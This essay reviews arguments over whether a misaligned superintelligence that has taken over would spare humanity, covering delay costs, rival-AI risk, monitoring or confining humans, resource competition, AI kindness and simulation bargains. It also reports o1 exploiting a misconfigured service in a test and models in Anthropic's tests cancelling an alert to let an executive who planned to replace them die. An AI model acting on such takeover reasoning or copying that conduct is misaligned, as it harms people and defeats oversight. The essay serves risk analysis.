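Giving humans the whole Solar System would delay the AI longer, because the next star is 4.25 light-years away, as *on eating the sun* notes. A probe travelling at half the speed of light would take eight and a half years to get there. If the AI could build nothing large before then, it would lose about one part in 600 million of the reachable universe.

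The AI could shorten this delay by borrowing the Sun first, for the few hours that Armstrong and Sandberg's launches would take, but humans would have to trust it to give the Sun back. Armstrong and Sandberg add that dust in the Milky Way might force the probes to stop at staging points thousands of light-years away. The AI could build these without keeping the Solar System.

The AI might lose nothing from some of the delay. Ord points out that waiting a year would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft even one part in 5 billion faster. A patient AI might therefore spend years improving its probes before launching most of them, and it could house people or move its factories off Earth in the meantime.

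### Impatient and competing AIs

An impatient AI values resources less the later it gets them. If its discount rate is *r* per year and everything is delayed by *T* years, it loses a fraction 1 − e^(−*rT*) of the total value. The next table applies this formula to each set of terms, using delays of two days for very fast uploading, a month for shelters, a year for Earth and eight and a half years for the Solar System.

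| What humans get | Delay | Cost to a patient AI | Cost at 0.001% a year | Cost at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life as uploads | 2 days | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 18 million | 0.05% |
| Shelters | 1 month | 1 in 60 billion | 1 in 1.2 million | 0.8% |
| Earth intact | 1 year | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 10% |
| The Solar System | 8.5 years | 1 in 600 million | 1 in 12,000 | 57% |

The low figures hold only if the AI is almost perfectly patient. At a discount rate of about 0.000001% a year, the value of a resource takes 58 million years to halve, but a month's delay still reduces it by a billionth. Greenblatt recognises an exception for less patient AIs, meaning those for which a month's delay would reduce the value by much more than a millionth. A loss of a millionth a month corresponds to a discount rate of about 0.001% a year, far below any rate that people use in ordinary financial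 decisions.

Impatience also makes a loss near the Sun a larger share of everything an AI values. If it discounts the future at 10% a year, a star it will reach in a thousand years is worth practically nothing to it now, so nearly everything it wants is in the Solar System or around the closest stars. Leaving a ring open in the swarm might then lose it a noticeable fraction of 1% of everything it values, while a patient AI would never notice the loss. A partial swarm that left most of the Sun's power uncollected would be a very large sacrifice.

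An AI could behave impatiently without having impatient goals. If it had a 1% chance each year of losing everything to an enemy or an accident, it would have the same reason to hurry as an AI with a 1% discount rate, at least until it was safe. But Greenblatt notes that most kinds of impatience would also make an AI less interested in taking over, because much of the value might be gone by the time it won. Such an AI would be more willing to accept an offer from humans instead.

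Competition can make even a patient AI lose a lot by delaying. Suppose two equally strong AIs are both doubling their industry every seven months, and one pauses for a month to build shelters. It ends up about 10% smaller than its rival. If the two later divide the stars in proportion to their size, it gets 5% less than it would have without the pause. That loss is about 3 billion times what it would lose from galaxies receding out of reach in a month. Both could avoid the competitive loss by agreeing to pause together, but each would need to know that the other was keeping to the agreement.

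### The risk of a rival

Living humans could also build another superintelligence. In a footnote to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that taking people apart sounds much easier than monitoring them well enough to stop every attempt, especially if they were trying to evade the monitors. But a rough estimate suggests that monitoring would take little energy. If the AI assigned the computing power of a thousand uploads to watch each person, at 38 watts per upload, it would need about 300 terawatts, which is fifteen times humanity's present energy use but less than a trillionth of the Sun's output.

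The chance that the monitoring would fail matters much more. If a rival would take everything, a one-in-a-million chance of a rival reduces the AI's expected resources by a millionth, as much as a delay of 5,000 years would. To keep this expected loss below a billionth, the AI would have to be almost certain that humans could not create a rival. It's hard to see how it could be that certain while humans still had computer factories and laboratories of their own.

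For an AI, the relevant risk is how much more dangerous it would be to spare people than to try to kill everyone, which would also be risky. People who survived the attempt might fight back, and Greenblatt suggests that killing fewer people could help an AI keep human allies while it still needed them. The extra risk of sparing people would also fall over time. Once the AI's probes had left at nearly the speed of light, a rival that appeared on Earth years later could not overtake them, so it could threaten only what remained nearby.

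Nesov thinks a sufficiently strong AI could keep humans harmless within the small budget it gave them, perhaps by denying them direct access to the physical world. Keeping them harmless would be easy if they were uploads and fairly easy if they lived in shelters. It would be harder on an intact Earth, where people could build machines in secret, and harder still if humans controlled a whole solar system. An AI would therefore take the most risk by granting the terms people would like best.

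Greenblatt's estimate of under a billionth excludes this risk because it applies to an AI that already holds effectively all the power. He doubts that an extremely small motive would do much to prevent killings that helped an AI win or keep control. He guesses that even if industrial expansion didn't wipe humans out, about 25% of people would die in such killings on average.

The third premise therefore holds for a patient AI that has already secured its position. Even giving up the whole Solar System would take only about two billionths of what such an AI could otherwise have. For an AI that discounted the future at 10% a year, only keeping humans as uploads, or perhaps in shelters, would be a small sacrifice. An AI that still feared humans might build a rival might consider an intact, self-governing Earth a large sacrifice, however patient it was. But it could offer the same people supervised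 shelters at much less risk, and return Earth to them once its probes were out of reach.

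## Competition for energy, land and materials before space is settled

The Sun's output could make everyone rich, but only after someone builds the machines to collect it. Until then, humans and AIs would have to share Earth's energy, land and materials, and within a few years industry could need more of these than the planet can supply. People would still need food during this period, even if they were due to receive vast wealth from space decades later.

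### Waste heat after six doublings

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Humanity uses 2 × 10^13 watts, or 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, which has little effect on the global climate. After six doublings, industry would use 64 times as much, or about 1.3 × 10^15 watts. That is 2.5 watts per square metre, slightly more than the warming effect of about 2.3 from all the carbon dioxide that humans have added to the air.

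This heat would directly warm the planet by about 0.7 degrees. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and such feedbacks could eventually bring the total to about two degrees. Greenhouse warming would add to that.

| Doublings | Power (watts) | Heat per square metre | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10^13 | 0.04 W | Present use |
| 6 | 1.3 × 10^15 | 2.5 W | The effect of added carbon dioxide |
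| 10 | 2 × 10^16 | 40 W | A sixth of the sunlight Earth absorbs |
| 13 | 1.6 × 10^17 | 320 W | Nearly all the sunlight that reaches Earth |

Energy use has grown about tenfold per century, and at that rate six doublings take 180 years. Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth* quotes the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, who expects waste heat to warm Earth by about three degrees within a thousand years. If industry doubled every year, six doublings would take six years, and the warming Chaisson expects would arrive within about a decade.

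If robots and AIs did all the work, industrial capacity could plausibly double about once a year. Binder (2026), in *The AI industrial explosion, part 1*, calculates how fast factories and machines could produce more of themselves under that condition, using American government tables of what each of 398 industries buys from the others. With today's production methods, they would double every nine months to 1.2 years if owners reinvested everything, or every 1.2 to 2.2 years if people consumed part of the output. *The industrial explosion* also estimates about one year. Binder adds that the present economy would first need several years to shift towards mining, metals and machinery.

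More efficient machines would delay the heat problem, but not by much. If each unit of output needed half as much energy, industry could double its output only one more time before reaching the same heat limit.

### Land, water and minerals

The amount of heat added to Earth also depends on the energy source. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, point out that fossil and nuclear power add new heat, while solar and wind power redirect heat that the Sun already supplies. Calling solar and wind safe for this reason, as they do, is too strong, because solar panels can absorb sunlight that the ground would have reflected. Desert sand reflects about a third of the sunlight that falls on it and a dark panel reflects less than a tenth, so panels in a desert can add about as much heat as they produce in electricity.

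Solar power also needs land. In *The AI industrial explosion, part 4*, Binder estimates that panels on all of Earth's land would supply about 6 × 10^15 watts. Supplying the power needed after six doublings would therefore take about a fifth of the land, nearly twice the area that farmers now use for crops. Panels floating on the oceans could supply much more, but would probably cost more.

Minerals are a softer limit. Mining gets harder as the best deposits run out, but Binder finds that this barely slows growth in the first few doublings because metals can often replace one another, as aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. But building enough equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the known oil reserves. A solar industry of 10^15 watts would need 884 million tonnes of copper, out of known reserves of 980 million, and tin would run short at about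 the same scale.

The supply of fresh water depends mostly on energy, since seawater can be desalinated. Humans take about 4,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water a year from rivers, lakes and wells. Producing that much by desalination would use about 7% of humanity's present power, plus the power needed to pump the water inland. An industry 64 times the size of today's could easily supply that power, but a farmer competing with it for electricity might not be able to afford the water.

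### Comparative advantage and the living wage

Some economists are less worried, because people can gain from trade even with a partner that does everything better. A producer has a *comparative advantage* in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than its trading partner would. Noah Smith (2024) uses this principle in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* to argue that humans might keep well-paid work even if AI became better at every task.

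Suppose some amount of computing power could provide an hour of medical care worth $1,000, while a human doctor's hour is worth $200. If the same computing power could do $2,000 of electrical engineering, using it for medicine would give up $1,000 of value, so the AI should do the engineering while the human sees the patient. Smith adds that making AI more abundant doesn't remove the human's comparative advantage, because a richer society finds more valuable uses for AI. In a country with an average income of $10 million, people might happily pay $300 for a haircut.

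The argument relies on a shortage of computing power, which limits AI but not humans, who are limited by time instead (Econlib, *AI and comparative advantage*). As long as chips are scarce, AIs can't do everything, and people can do the rest.

*Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* objects that comparative advantage doesn't determine wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains. In slides published by the Technology Policy Institute (2021), the economist Anton Korinek explains that if a machine can replace a worker, competition holds the worker's wage down to the cost of using the machine. That wage could be less than the worker needs to live on.

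Binder's cost figures give a rough idea of how low wages could fall. He assumes that a $30,000 robot body working almost continuously replaces four people, and that a $425,000 server, including its building and power supply, does the mental work of 130. Replacing one manual worker takes a share of both, or about $11,000 of equipment, while replacing one office worker takes only a share of the server, or about $3,300. If owners wanted to earn back the price within a year, people could charge little more than those amounts, plus a little for electricity, for a year of the same work. Whether someone could live on $3,300 a year would depend on the price of food and housing.

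Cheap machines could make most goods cheaper, but they would also compete for the land and energy that people need. In Yudkowsky's example of two countries, Freedonia makes ten hot dogs in six hours and fifteen buns in four, while Sylvania needs ten hours for either. If Sylvania specialises in hot dogs, both countries can have the same meals for less work, and Sylvania spends 45 hours making 45 hot dogs. Freedonian workers could make them in 27. If Freedonia could produce new workers at will and lacked only land, it would gain more by getting Sylvania's land than by buying its hot dogs.

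The textbook version of comparative advantage takes the number of workers on each side as given, but the owners of AI can turn energy and materials into more AI labour. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* concludes that if AIs can do the same work with fewer physical inputs than humans need, it would be profitable to use the inputs that now support humans to run more AIs.

Land could support far more mental work by powering AI than by growing food for people. Feeding one person takes about 0.2 hectares of cropland. By Binder's estimate, solar panels on that land would supply about 80 kilowatts, enough to run almost seven of his servers, which could do the mental work of nearly 900 people. This assumes that matching a human brain takes 10^15 operations per second, but nobody knows the true figure to within a factor of a hundred. If it were a hundred times higher, the servers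 could still do the mental work of about nine people.

### What happened to horses

This has already happened to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, and about a quarter of its harvested cropland grew their feed. By 1960 it had about 3 million. Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their work was worth less than it cost to keep them. Smith thinks feed mattered less than city land for stables and the time people spent caring for the animals, both of which had become more valuable in other uses.

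Smith grants that the same could happen to humans. If more energy is enough to make more computing power, AI owners might bid up the price of energy until people could not afford fuel or even food. He notes that markets have already moved scarce resources away from local people. Cash crops probably worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late nineteenth century, and farming businesses take most of the Colorado River's water while nearby households sometimes run short.

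Smith gives two reasons to expect a better result this time. Governments would probably limit AI's use of energy or tax its owners before they let their citizens starve. Computing power may also stay scarce for reasons other than energy, since the cost of a chip factory has historically doubled about every four years. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he put more weight on government action and recommended laws to stop data centres from using too much of the land and energy that people need.

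It is uncertain how long a chip shortage would protect wages. A commenter on Binder's essay argues that doubling chip production every year could be very hard because chipmaking is so complex and its equipment takes so long to order. Binder replies that chips are too small a part of all physical capital to hold back an economy built for growth. Even if the commenter is right, the shortage would protect people only temporarily.

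Horses are an imperfect comparison because they owned nothing and couldn't vote. A person with land could rent it to an AI company and live on the income. People who had only their labour to sell would be in the most danger.

### Who collects the scarcity rents

A *scarcity rent* is income from owning something that others want and can't easily make more of. *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) models humans and machines as two populations that depend on the same fixed supply of land and energy. Each grows or shrinks according to how much it gets per member. If machines can turn land and energy into income more efficiently than humans can, their owners can keep adding machines, which leaves less land and energy for humans.

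Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz call this the "return of scarcity". *Korinek & Stiglitz — AI, Innovator Rents and Non-Distortionary Redistribution* finds that competition for land drives up its price, real wages fall, and owners of things that nobody can reproduce receive all the rents. Real wages fall because people also need land for housing and food, and this can happen even while total output rises.

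Other economists expect machines to remain the scarcest resource. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) assume that software can spread almost instantly while computers and robots take time to build. In their model, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of those machines. They observe that people in any one country would be equally badly off whether the owners were foreigners or autonomous AIs.

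Both accounts can be right, at different times. While each machine quickly earns back its price, machine owners get most of the gains. After the number of machines has doubled several times, machines could be plentiful and land, power or room for waste heat scarce, and rents would then go to whoever controlled those scarce resources.

Song's model suggests that rising land rents aren't inevitable. In the model, they rise only when total spending on automated goods falls, which depends on how quickly people tire of those goods. Song also finds that owners of computing power lose their rents if better software lets the same chips meet all demand, but keep them if chips continue to limit output.

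However, the automated industry in this model uses no land or fixed energy supply. Real data centres and solar farms would use both, so early competition could raise rents even when the model predicts they will fall.

### Data centres and electricity prices

Data centres offer a small, early example of competition for energy. In 2024 they used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity, around 1.5% of the world's total. That is an average of 47 gigawatts, or about 0.2% of the power humans use from all energy sources.

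Data centres have already affected some electricity prices. PJM runs the electricity grid for 13 American states and Washington, DC, and holds auctions that pay power stations to be available. The price rose from about $29 a day for each megawatt in 2024–25 to about $270 in 2025–26, and the next two auctions hit a cap of about $330. PJM's independent monitor blamed most of the first rise on data centres, including some not yet built. Households pay part of the increase through their bills and cannot outbid data-centre companies.

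These prices rose largely because developers can plan a data centre faster than anyone can build and connect a power station, so they aren't evidence that Earth is running out of energy. More demand doesn't always raise bills, either. Between 2019 and 2024, American states where demand grew fastest tended to have smaller price increases, because more customers shared the fixed cost of the grid.

Forecasts have also been badly wrong. In *Hey Grok, What's a Waste of Energy?*, McKibben cites the energy analyst Amory Lovins's reminder that in 1999 the American coal industry expected information technology to need half the country's electricity by 2020, but data centres used about 2%. Scientific American's *AI’s Power Needs Will Destroy the Renewable Energy Revolution* warns that AI could absorb the gains from cheap solar power, but it also notes that panels have become about 20% cheaper each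 time the world's installed capacity doubled. Building more panels for data centres could therefore make electricity cheaper for everyone, until good sites became scarce.

### Getting through the early years

In principle, people could borrow against later abundance. Suppose someone was certain to receive 2 billion times today's energy use in twenty years. If investments doubled every year, they would grow about a millionfold in that time, so a lender who trusted the claim could value it now at about 2,000 times today's energy use.

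Total consumption still couldn't exceed what Earth produced at the time, but people with secure claims could bid against AI owners for food and housing.

Owning land or shares now would help in the same way, assuming AIs and governments respect the titles. But ownership is very uneven. Growiec and colleagues suggest giving everyone a stake in capital or paying a basic income from taxes on it. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that a tax on land doesn't reduce the amount of land, so governments could redistribute the rents without discouraging production.

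Governments could also reserve energy and land for people directly. After total power use had doubled six times, humanity's present use would be a sixty-fourth of the total, and an industry doubling every year would replace that amount in about eight days. Reserving farmland would take a larger share, since crops and pasture cover over a third of all land. The solar panels needed for six doublings would still fit on about a third of the remaining land, though much of that remaining land is forest, mountain or ice.

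Reserving land would not protect people from heat, which spreads across the whole planet. Limiting this heat to one watt per square metre would stop growth in energy use on Earth before the fifth doubling. Engineers could cancel the heat from six doublings by reflecting about 1% of the sunlight that Earth now absorbs. After ten doublings they would have to reflect about a sixth of it, and crops would suffer.

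Any such limit would be hard to keep if rivals were competing. In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Binder compares two countries that start out equal, one reinvesting everything and the other reinvesting half. After two years, the first produces about twice as much. He argues that this makes restraint unstable, so a limit would probably need an agreement covering every major power.

Moving industry into space early would relieve the pressure on Earth, but rockets could not move it fast enough. Even if each kilogram of equipment supplied 100 watts, which is optimistic today, matching humanity's present power use would take 2 million launches of 100 tonnes each. The heat released by the launches, which Zhu and Zhu warn about, is a minor problem, since equipment this light would take about two months to produce as much energy as its launch released.

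Space industry would therefore have to grow mostly from material already there. If it started with one gigawatt on the Moon and doubled every seven months, the average rate in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury, it would take about eight years to match humanity's present power use. Industry on Earth, doubling every year, would complete six doublings two years earlier. Starting early in space would make a large difference, but companies would have little reason to while building on Earth was cheaper, unless they had to pay for the heat they released and the land they used.

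## Whether an AI would pay a small cost for humans

A patient AI that faces no threats could keep everyone alive using much less than a billionth of its resources. The fourth premise of the argument from abundance is that it would choose to do so. It might do this because it cares slightly about humans, or because someone else, perhaps very far away, gives it something in return.

### Cheap things that nobody does

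The billionaire in Yudkowsky's $77 comparison is Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion at the time. Yudkowsky argues that such spending depends almost entirely on whether someone wants to pay for something, and very little on how rich they are.

Random generosity wouldn't help humans much. If Arnault bought one $77 thing after another, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion purchases, having missed nearly everything he could have bought. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that hardly anyone keeps a pile of forty-one stones in the house or feeds sugar to the nearest anthill, though most people easily could. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI would use 800 gigawatts to keep humans alive only if it preferred this to everything else it could do with that power.

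These examples show that needing few resources isn't enough to get something done. They don't show that an AI would have no reason to give up a few resources for humans, and AIs are much more closely connected to humans than people are to piles of stones. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes, who is otherwise sceptical, expects that most AIs would prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, because humans are so prominent in the training data. The commenter doubts only that an AI would still prefer humans to whatever else it could make from the same matter.

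An AI might also leave humans alone because it wanted very little for itself. Yudkowsky thinks competition makes this unlikely. He argues that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He also argues that training on hard problems produces persistence. For example, in a 2024 security test, OpenAI's model o1 was asked to break into a program that had failed to start. It scanned the network, found a badly configured service, and used it to restart the program with a command that printed the answer.

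This is good evidence that training can make a model persistent at a task, but weak evidence that the model would try to take a whole star. Yudkowsky also argues that training may leave an AI with a jumble of perhaps a hundred goals. If even one is open-ended, the AI can always do a little better on that goal by using more energy. But one of those goals might also concern humans.

### How likely a little kindness is

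Christiano makes this second point. He uses "kindness" to mean a willingness to use some resources to help weak creatures that already exist get what they want. The more varied an AI's preferences are, the more likely it is that at least one of them is kind. Training would do little to remove a preference so weak that it hardly affected behaviour.

Christiano also points out that humans are the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, and that they are at least slightly kind. He thinks they would collectively spend much more than a millionth of their resources on what weaker creatures want. This seems right, since the world produces over $100 trillion of goods and services a year, a millionth of that is a little over $100 million, and some individual animal charities spend more. Someone who is 90% sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth is predicting that it will be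 at least a million times less kind than the only known example. Christiano has not seen an argument that supports so much confidence.

As Christiano understands him, Yudkowsky argues that human kindness came from a series of accidents. Our ancestors traded favours, lived mostly among relatives, and understood other people partly by imagining themselves in their place. Evolution on another planet might occasionally produce something similar, but training an AI almost certainly would not.

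Christiano draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same list. If many separate causes each made humans a little kinder, kindness probably doesn't depend on one rare coincidence. AIs also have their own causes of kindness, since they learn by imitating human writing and developers reward them for treating people well. He accepts one important difference, which is that evolution shaped human values before humans were very clever, while developers keep training AIs as they become more capable. If kindness often lowered an AI's scores, training might eventually remove it.

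Humans also slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, and they spend far more on eating animals than on protecting them. Christiano answers that people kill cows for a substantial gain and would not do it for a trivial one. An AI that resembled humans in this respect would spare us if it considered a billionth of its resources trivial.

### Care that people might not recognise

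Soares accepts that people might have an enjoyable future if an AI devoted even a trillionth of its resources to helping them in the right way, but he doubts that it would choose the right way. If it granted everyone's wishes, for example, some people would make wishes that destroyed them, and perhaps only the most careful would survive unharmed. It's also unclear what granting a baby's wishes would mean, or whether the AI should let the baby grow up first.

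His objection applies to human kindness too. Soares says he might pay $5 to give all fish what they want. But he would rather spend it on helping them develop into creatures that understood friendship, even though they haven't asked for this. An AI with a slight interest in humans might likewise prefer to spend its resources on some "improved" version of us than on giving us what we want.

Christiano replies that if the fish could talk and said they hated the plan, most people would try something else. An AI doesn't need a complete theory of human interests to work out that people don't want to die, and leaving them alone would avoid most of the mistakes Soares describes. This seems a good answer if the AI wants to help the people who exist, but it is less convincing if the AI merely likes having humans around, as someone might like having trees in a garden and still prune them.

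The debate did make Soares think it slightly more likely that an AI would keep people and reshape them to suit itself. Greenblatt counts such changes as death if they make someone a very different person without their informed consent. A commenter on his notes adds that some AIs might be satisfied with imitations of people, just as a child who wants a pet can be satisfied with a soft toy.

Another commenter observes that an AI with many slight preferences could have several about Earth. It might want the planet to be beautiful, economically productive or free of cancer, and it could achieve all of these without the planet's present inhabitants. Greenblatt answers that even an AI that destroyed Earth for such a purpose could keep the people alive elsewhere using few resources.

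### Evidence from current models

Current language models usually behave as though they care about people. One commenter, writing in 2025, thinks they have a mixture of motives that includes kindness, but gives about a 50% chance that a more advanced AI, once it could reason about its own goals, would in effect pursue only its strongest motive.

Models have also behaved in much less friendly ways in tests. In June 2025 Anthropic published experiments in which models from several companies managed the email of a fictional firm. In one deliberately extreme version, an executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a room without enough oxygen. Most of the models tested cancelled the emergency alert that would have brought help.

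Neither kind of evidence settles much. Developers reward kind behaviour, so models would behave kindly now even if they would stop after gaining power. The Anthropic scenario was artificial and made the executive's survival a direct threat to the model's goals, whereas the fourth premise concerns an AI that is already secure and could spare everyone while losing almost nothing.

Nobody can test that situation with a chatbot. Yudkowsky similarly points out that an easygoing friend may seem to have no wish to rule the universe, but nobody has ever offered it to him. Even a model that was reliably generous in small experiments might not be generous at larger scales. If it gave away $1 out of $100, it might be following a rule to give 1%, or it might value the recipient's welfare at a little over $1. With a trillion dollars, it would give $10 billion in the first case but might still give only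 $1 in the second.

### A fraction of wealth or a ranking of uses

Much of the disagreement about AI comes from the same ambiguity about what it means to care slightly. Greenblatt imagines an AI that would give humans perhaps a billionth of its resources. His critics imagine one that puts each star to the use it ranks highest. Both AIs might care slightly about humans, but the second could still give them nothing.

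An AI that valued humans less than some other use of the same resources would choose the other use every time. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes illustrates this with fruit. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys peaches every time, rather than buying apples 1% of the time. If they get tired of peaches, they might switch to their second or third favourite fruit, but they may never get to apples if those are their tenth.

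Greenblatt answers that this describes a slight preference, whereas an AI with slight care would give up the same tiny fraction of its resources even after learning how much it had. This definition is reasonable, but it doesn't show that an AI with a little concern for humans would have that kind of concern.

Suppose an AI could eventually reach *R* galaxies and values each one equally, however many it already has. If it values human survival as much as *h* galaxies, and sparing humans would lose it a fraction *f* of the total, it spares them only if *h* is greater than *fR*. With 20 billion reachable galaxies, a month's delay from sparing humans would lose the AI about a third of a galaxy, so it would have to value human survival at more than that. If the same volume of space held ten times as many galaxies, the delay would lose ten times as many, and the AI would have to value human survival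 ten times as much.

If the AI's returns are logarithmic, so that it values *R* galaxies at ln(*R*), losing a small fraction *f* of them reduces its total value by about *f*, whatever the size of *R*. It would then accept a month's delay to spare humans if *h* were greater than about one 60-billionth, which is the difference in value between having all the galaxies and having all but a third of one.

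The effect of abundance therefore depends both on the AI's returns and on what sparing humans would require.

| AI's returns | Humans need a fixed amount, such as one planet | Humans need a fixed fraction, such as the loss from a month's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | More resources make no difference | More resources make sparing humans less likely |
| Logarithmic | More resources make sparing humans more likely | More resources make no difference |

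The total size of the universe helps humans in only one of the four cases, and that case probably isn't the most important, since a patient AI would lose more from delay than from giving up a planet. An AI with logarithmic returns might still spare humans in the other case, but only because the delay is short. Greenblatt's argument therefore depends more on how quickly an AI could build shelters than on how many galaxies it could reach.

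People often think in fractions. Many religions ask for a tenth of a person's income, and donors make similar pledges. But another critic in the comments considers this a human failure to take large numbers seriously, and argues that an AI with the same habit would be worse at many tasks. Greenblatt thinks it is too early to be so sure that every advanced AI would have linear returns. The first commenter accepts that fractions make sense for a mind that divides a budget among competing motives, but doubts that reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding success, usually produces such a mind.

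Even an AI that gave each of its concerns a fraction of its resources might have so many that it left too little for humans. If it divided its resources equally among a trillion causes, humans would get a trillionth, which is less than a month's delay would require. It might also never get round to such a small priority. Greenblatt grants that human organisations are bad at carrying out very minor aims that need very few resources and are unrelated to their main work, although he thinks an AI managing a huge industrial expansion might be better at it.

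An AI that sometimes changes its mind is also less likely to finish a long plan. Suppose saving Earth required it to choose Earth over something it preferred at ten separate steps, with a 1% chance of doing so each time. Its chance of finishing would be one in 10^20. A firm commitment would avoid this problem, but the AI would have to make it at the start.

Greenblatt's most persuasive example suggests a different kind of motive. He says that even fairly utilitarian people, who want to do as much good as possible, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy, or kill a planet of aliens to take its resources. These people are refusing to kill for that kind of gain, not setting aside a galaxy for the potential victims, and they would refuse in a small universe too.

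An AI with this sort of restraint would be safer for humans than one that gave them a billionth of its resources, because it would not compare their lives with other uses of the same matter. However, one commenter argues that respecting the wishes of existing beings is such a specific trait that anyone who expected an AI to have it would already have solved most of the alignment problem. Greenblatt thinks a weak version of the trait could appear without special effort, as it did in humans.

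Human restraint has limits as well. Another commenter imagines a planet of conscious beings who believe, because of their culture, that they should build an AI that will turn everyone, including their children, into paperclips. The beings would strongly object to any interference, but many humans would want to intervene. An AI might respect other beings in general and still make an exception for humans if it found human customs horrifying.

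### Payment from aliens, other worlds and simulators

An AI that cared nothing for humans might still spare them if someone offered it something in return. A secure AI would lose so little by sparing them that even a small reward might be enough.

Aliens are the simplest example of others who might give an AI a reason to keep humans alive. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) starts from a model by Robin Hanson and colleagues, which suggests that humans are early in cosmic history and that other expanding civilizations will appear later. An AI from Earth might eventually meet one. If it had wiped out its creators, the aliens might refuse to deal with it or might retaliate. Killing everyone is also irreversible, so keeping humans alive preserves the AI's option to decide later.

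The essay gives several reasons why this might fail. If sparing humans takes very few of an AI's resources, it proves little about the AI's character, just as a tiny donation proves little about a billionaire's. The AI might be able to fake evidence that its humans were happy, in which case aliens would have no reason to believe real evidence either. The aliens might instead find a way to inspect the AI's mind directly. A buyer who only wanted to study humans might be content with brain scans, so the AI could kill everyone and still have something to sell. Yudkowsky himself mentions that an AI might store people and sell them to aliens a billion years later.

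Parties the AI could never meet might also reward it for sparing humans. *Acausal trade* is an exchange between parties that cannot communicate or affect each other. Each predicts how the other would act and does something the other wants, expecting the same in return. For example, people in a world where alignment succeeded might make some paperclips because they expect a paperclip-making AI in a world where alignment failed to spare its humans.

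Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) describes how distant civilizations could influence places they don't control. A civilization could predict how a distant AI will act and, depending on that prediction, change something in its own region that the AI cares about. Bostrom thinks that such civilizations probably exist and that they might develop shared norms, but nobody knows whether those norms would protect humans.

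Whether an AI would cooperate depends on how it makes decisions. An AI that considers only the effects its actions cause would see no benefit in pleasing people it can never affect. An AI that thinks of itself as choosing for every agent that reasons the same way might see a large benefit in doing so. But if the first kind of AI suspects that it is in a simulation, it also has a reason to cooperate, because the people running the simulation could reward it directly.

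*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) builds on this by proposing that if humans somewhere succeed in making a safe superintelligence, they should simulate many civilizations that are about to build AI. When a simulated AI takes over, the humans check whether it changes its own code so that it will always leave people free on Earth. If it does so before it is clever enough to detect the simulation, they give it ten real planets.

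A real AI would then have to assign some probability *p* to being in one of these simulations. If it spares humans, it gains ten planets with probability *p* and loses one planet with probability 1 − *p*. An AI with linear returns should spare them if 10*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above about 9%.

The AI might lose far more than one planet by delaying. Matolcsi allows for a loss of up to one part in 100 million per year, partly because rival aliens might take some territory first. He thinks people would readily offer one part in 10 million, which is still ten times the loss, so the threshold is again about 9%. Unlike the argument from slight care, this one works on an AI that ranks every use of its resources and doesn't care about humans at all.

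Soares doubts that human survivors in other worlds would have enough resources to make the trade. Being 50% sure that humanity will solve alignment doesn't mean that humanity succeeds in half of all similar worlds. The problem may be too hard for a civilization like ours, in which case nearly all of those worlds fail. If the survivors' worlds had less than about one part in 4 × 10^22 of the weight of the worlds that failed, the survivors could not secure a single star for each failed world, even if they traded away everything they had.

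Matolcsi finds such extreme odds implausible. Tiny chance events affect who is born, who falls ill and who leads a country, and over decades these differences could easily change the outcome. He adds that if success were almost predetermined, Soares would have little reason to work on AI safety. Soares agrees that the odds look much better if the worlds began to differ several decades ago, but replies that survivors in those worlds would have far more failed civilizations to rescue, most of them full of strangers.

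The two later discussed a bet in private, and Soares withdrew one of his arguments. He had claimed that simulators couldn't tell which civilizations were real, so they would waste nearly all their effort on ones that never existed. He now accepts that convincing simulations could influence an AI despite this. He still thinks the proposal amounts to selling humans to aliens, and that the humans' fate afterwards would more likely be strange than pleasant.

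It's also uncertain whether the survivors would keep their promise. One commenter compares Matolcsi's promise to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books, which the adult would ignore. Matolcsi shares this worry, and wants to commit himself now because he expects to feel less strongly once he and his friends are safe. But the amounts are so small that a few people keeping their word might be enough.

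An AI that had already taken over could use the same strategy in reverse, simulating its own early history many times and rewarding the copies that ignored humans. Matolcsi replies that running the simulations takes few resources and that most would go to the rewards. An AI that values resources linearly has no reason to give up several planets to gain one, while some humans would gladly give up several to save a world full of people.

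Rival bidders are a harder problem because they might want something else done with humans. A collector might offer more for an untouched copy of humanity from the 2020s than for its descendants after a million years of change, and others might want humans kept in a zoo. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes argues that an AI unsure who the eventual buyer would be should scan everyone and store the results, since it could sell the scans to almost any buyer and rebuild living people for those who wanted them. Simulators might even want to reward ruthless AIs.

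Greenblatt thinks it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something almost as bad for people as death, because anyone who cared enough to pay would probably care about what people wanted, and keeping them physically alive would take only slightly more resources than scanning them. This is plausible if most of the bidders are kind, but if most are collectors, humans might be worse off than if no bidder valued them.

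### Greenblatt's estimates

In his notes, Greenblatt estimates how likely people are to survive if misaligned AIs have taken over. He gives an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a very small motive to keep humans alive, whether because they care or because someone else pays them to. He then gives a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough, for example because the AIs are impatient or competing with each other. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough.

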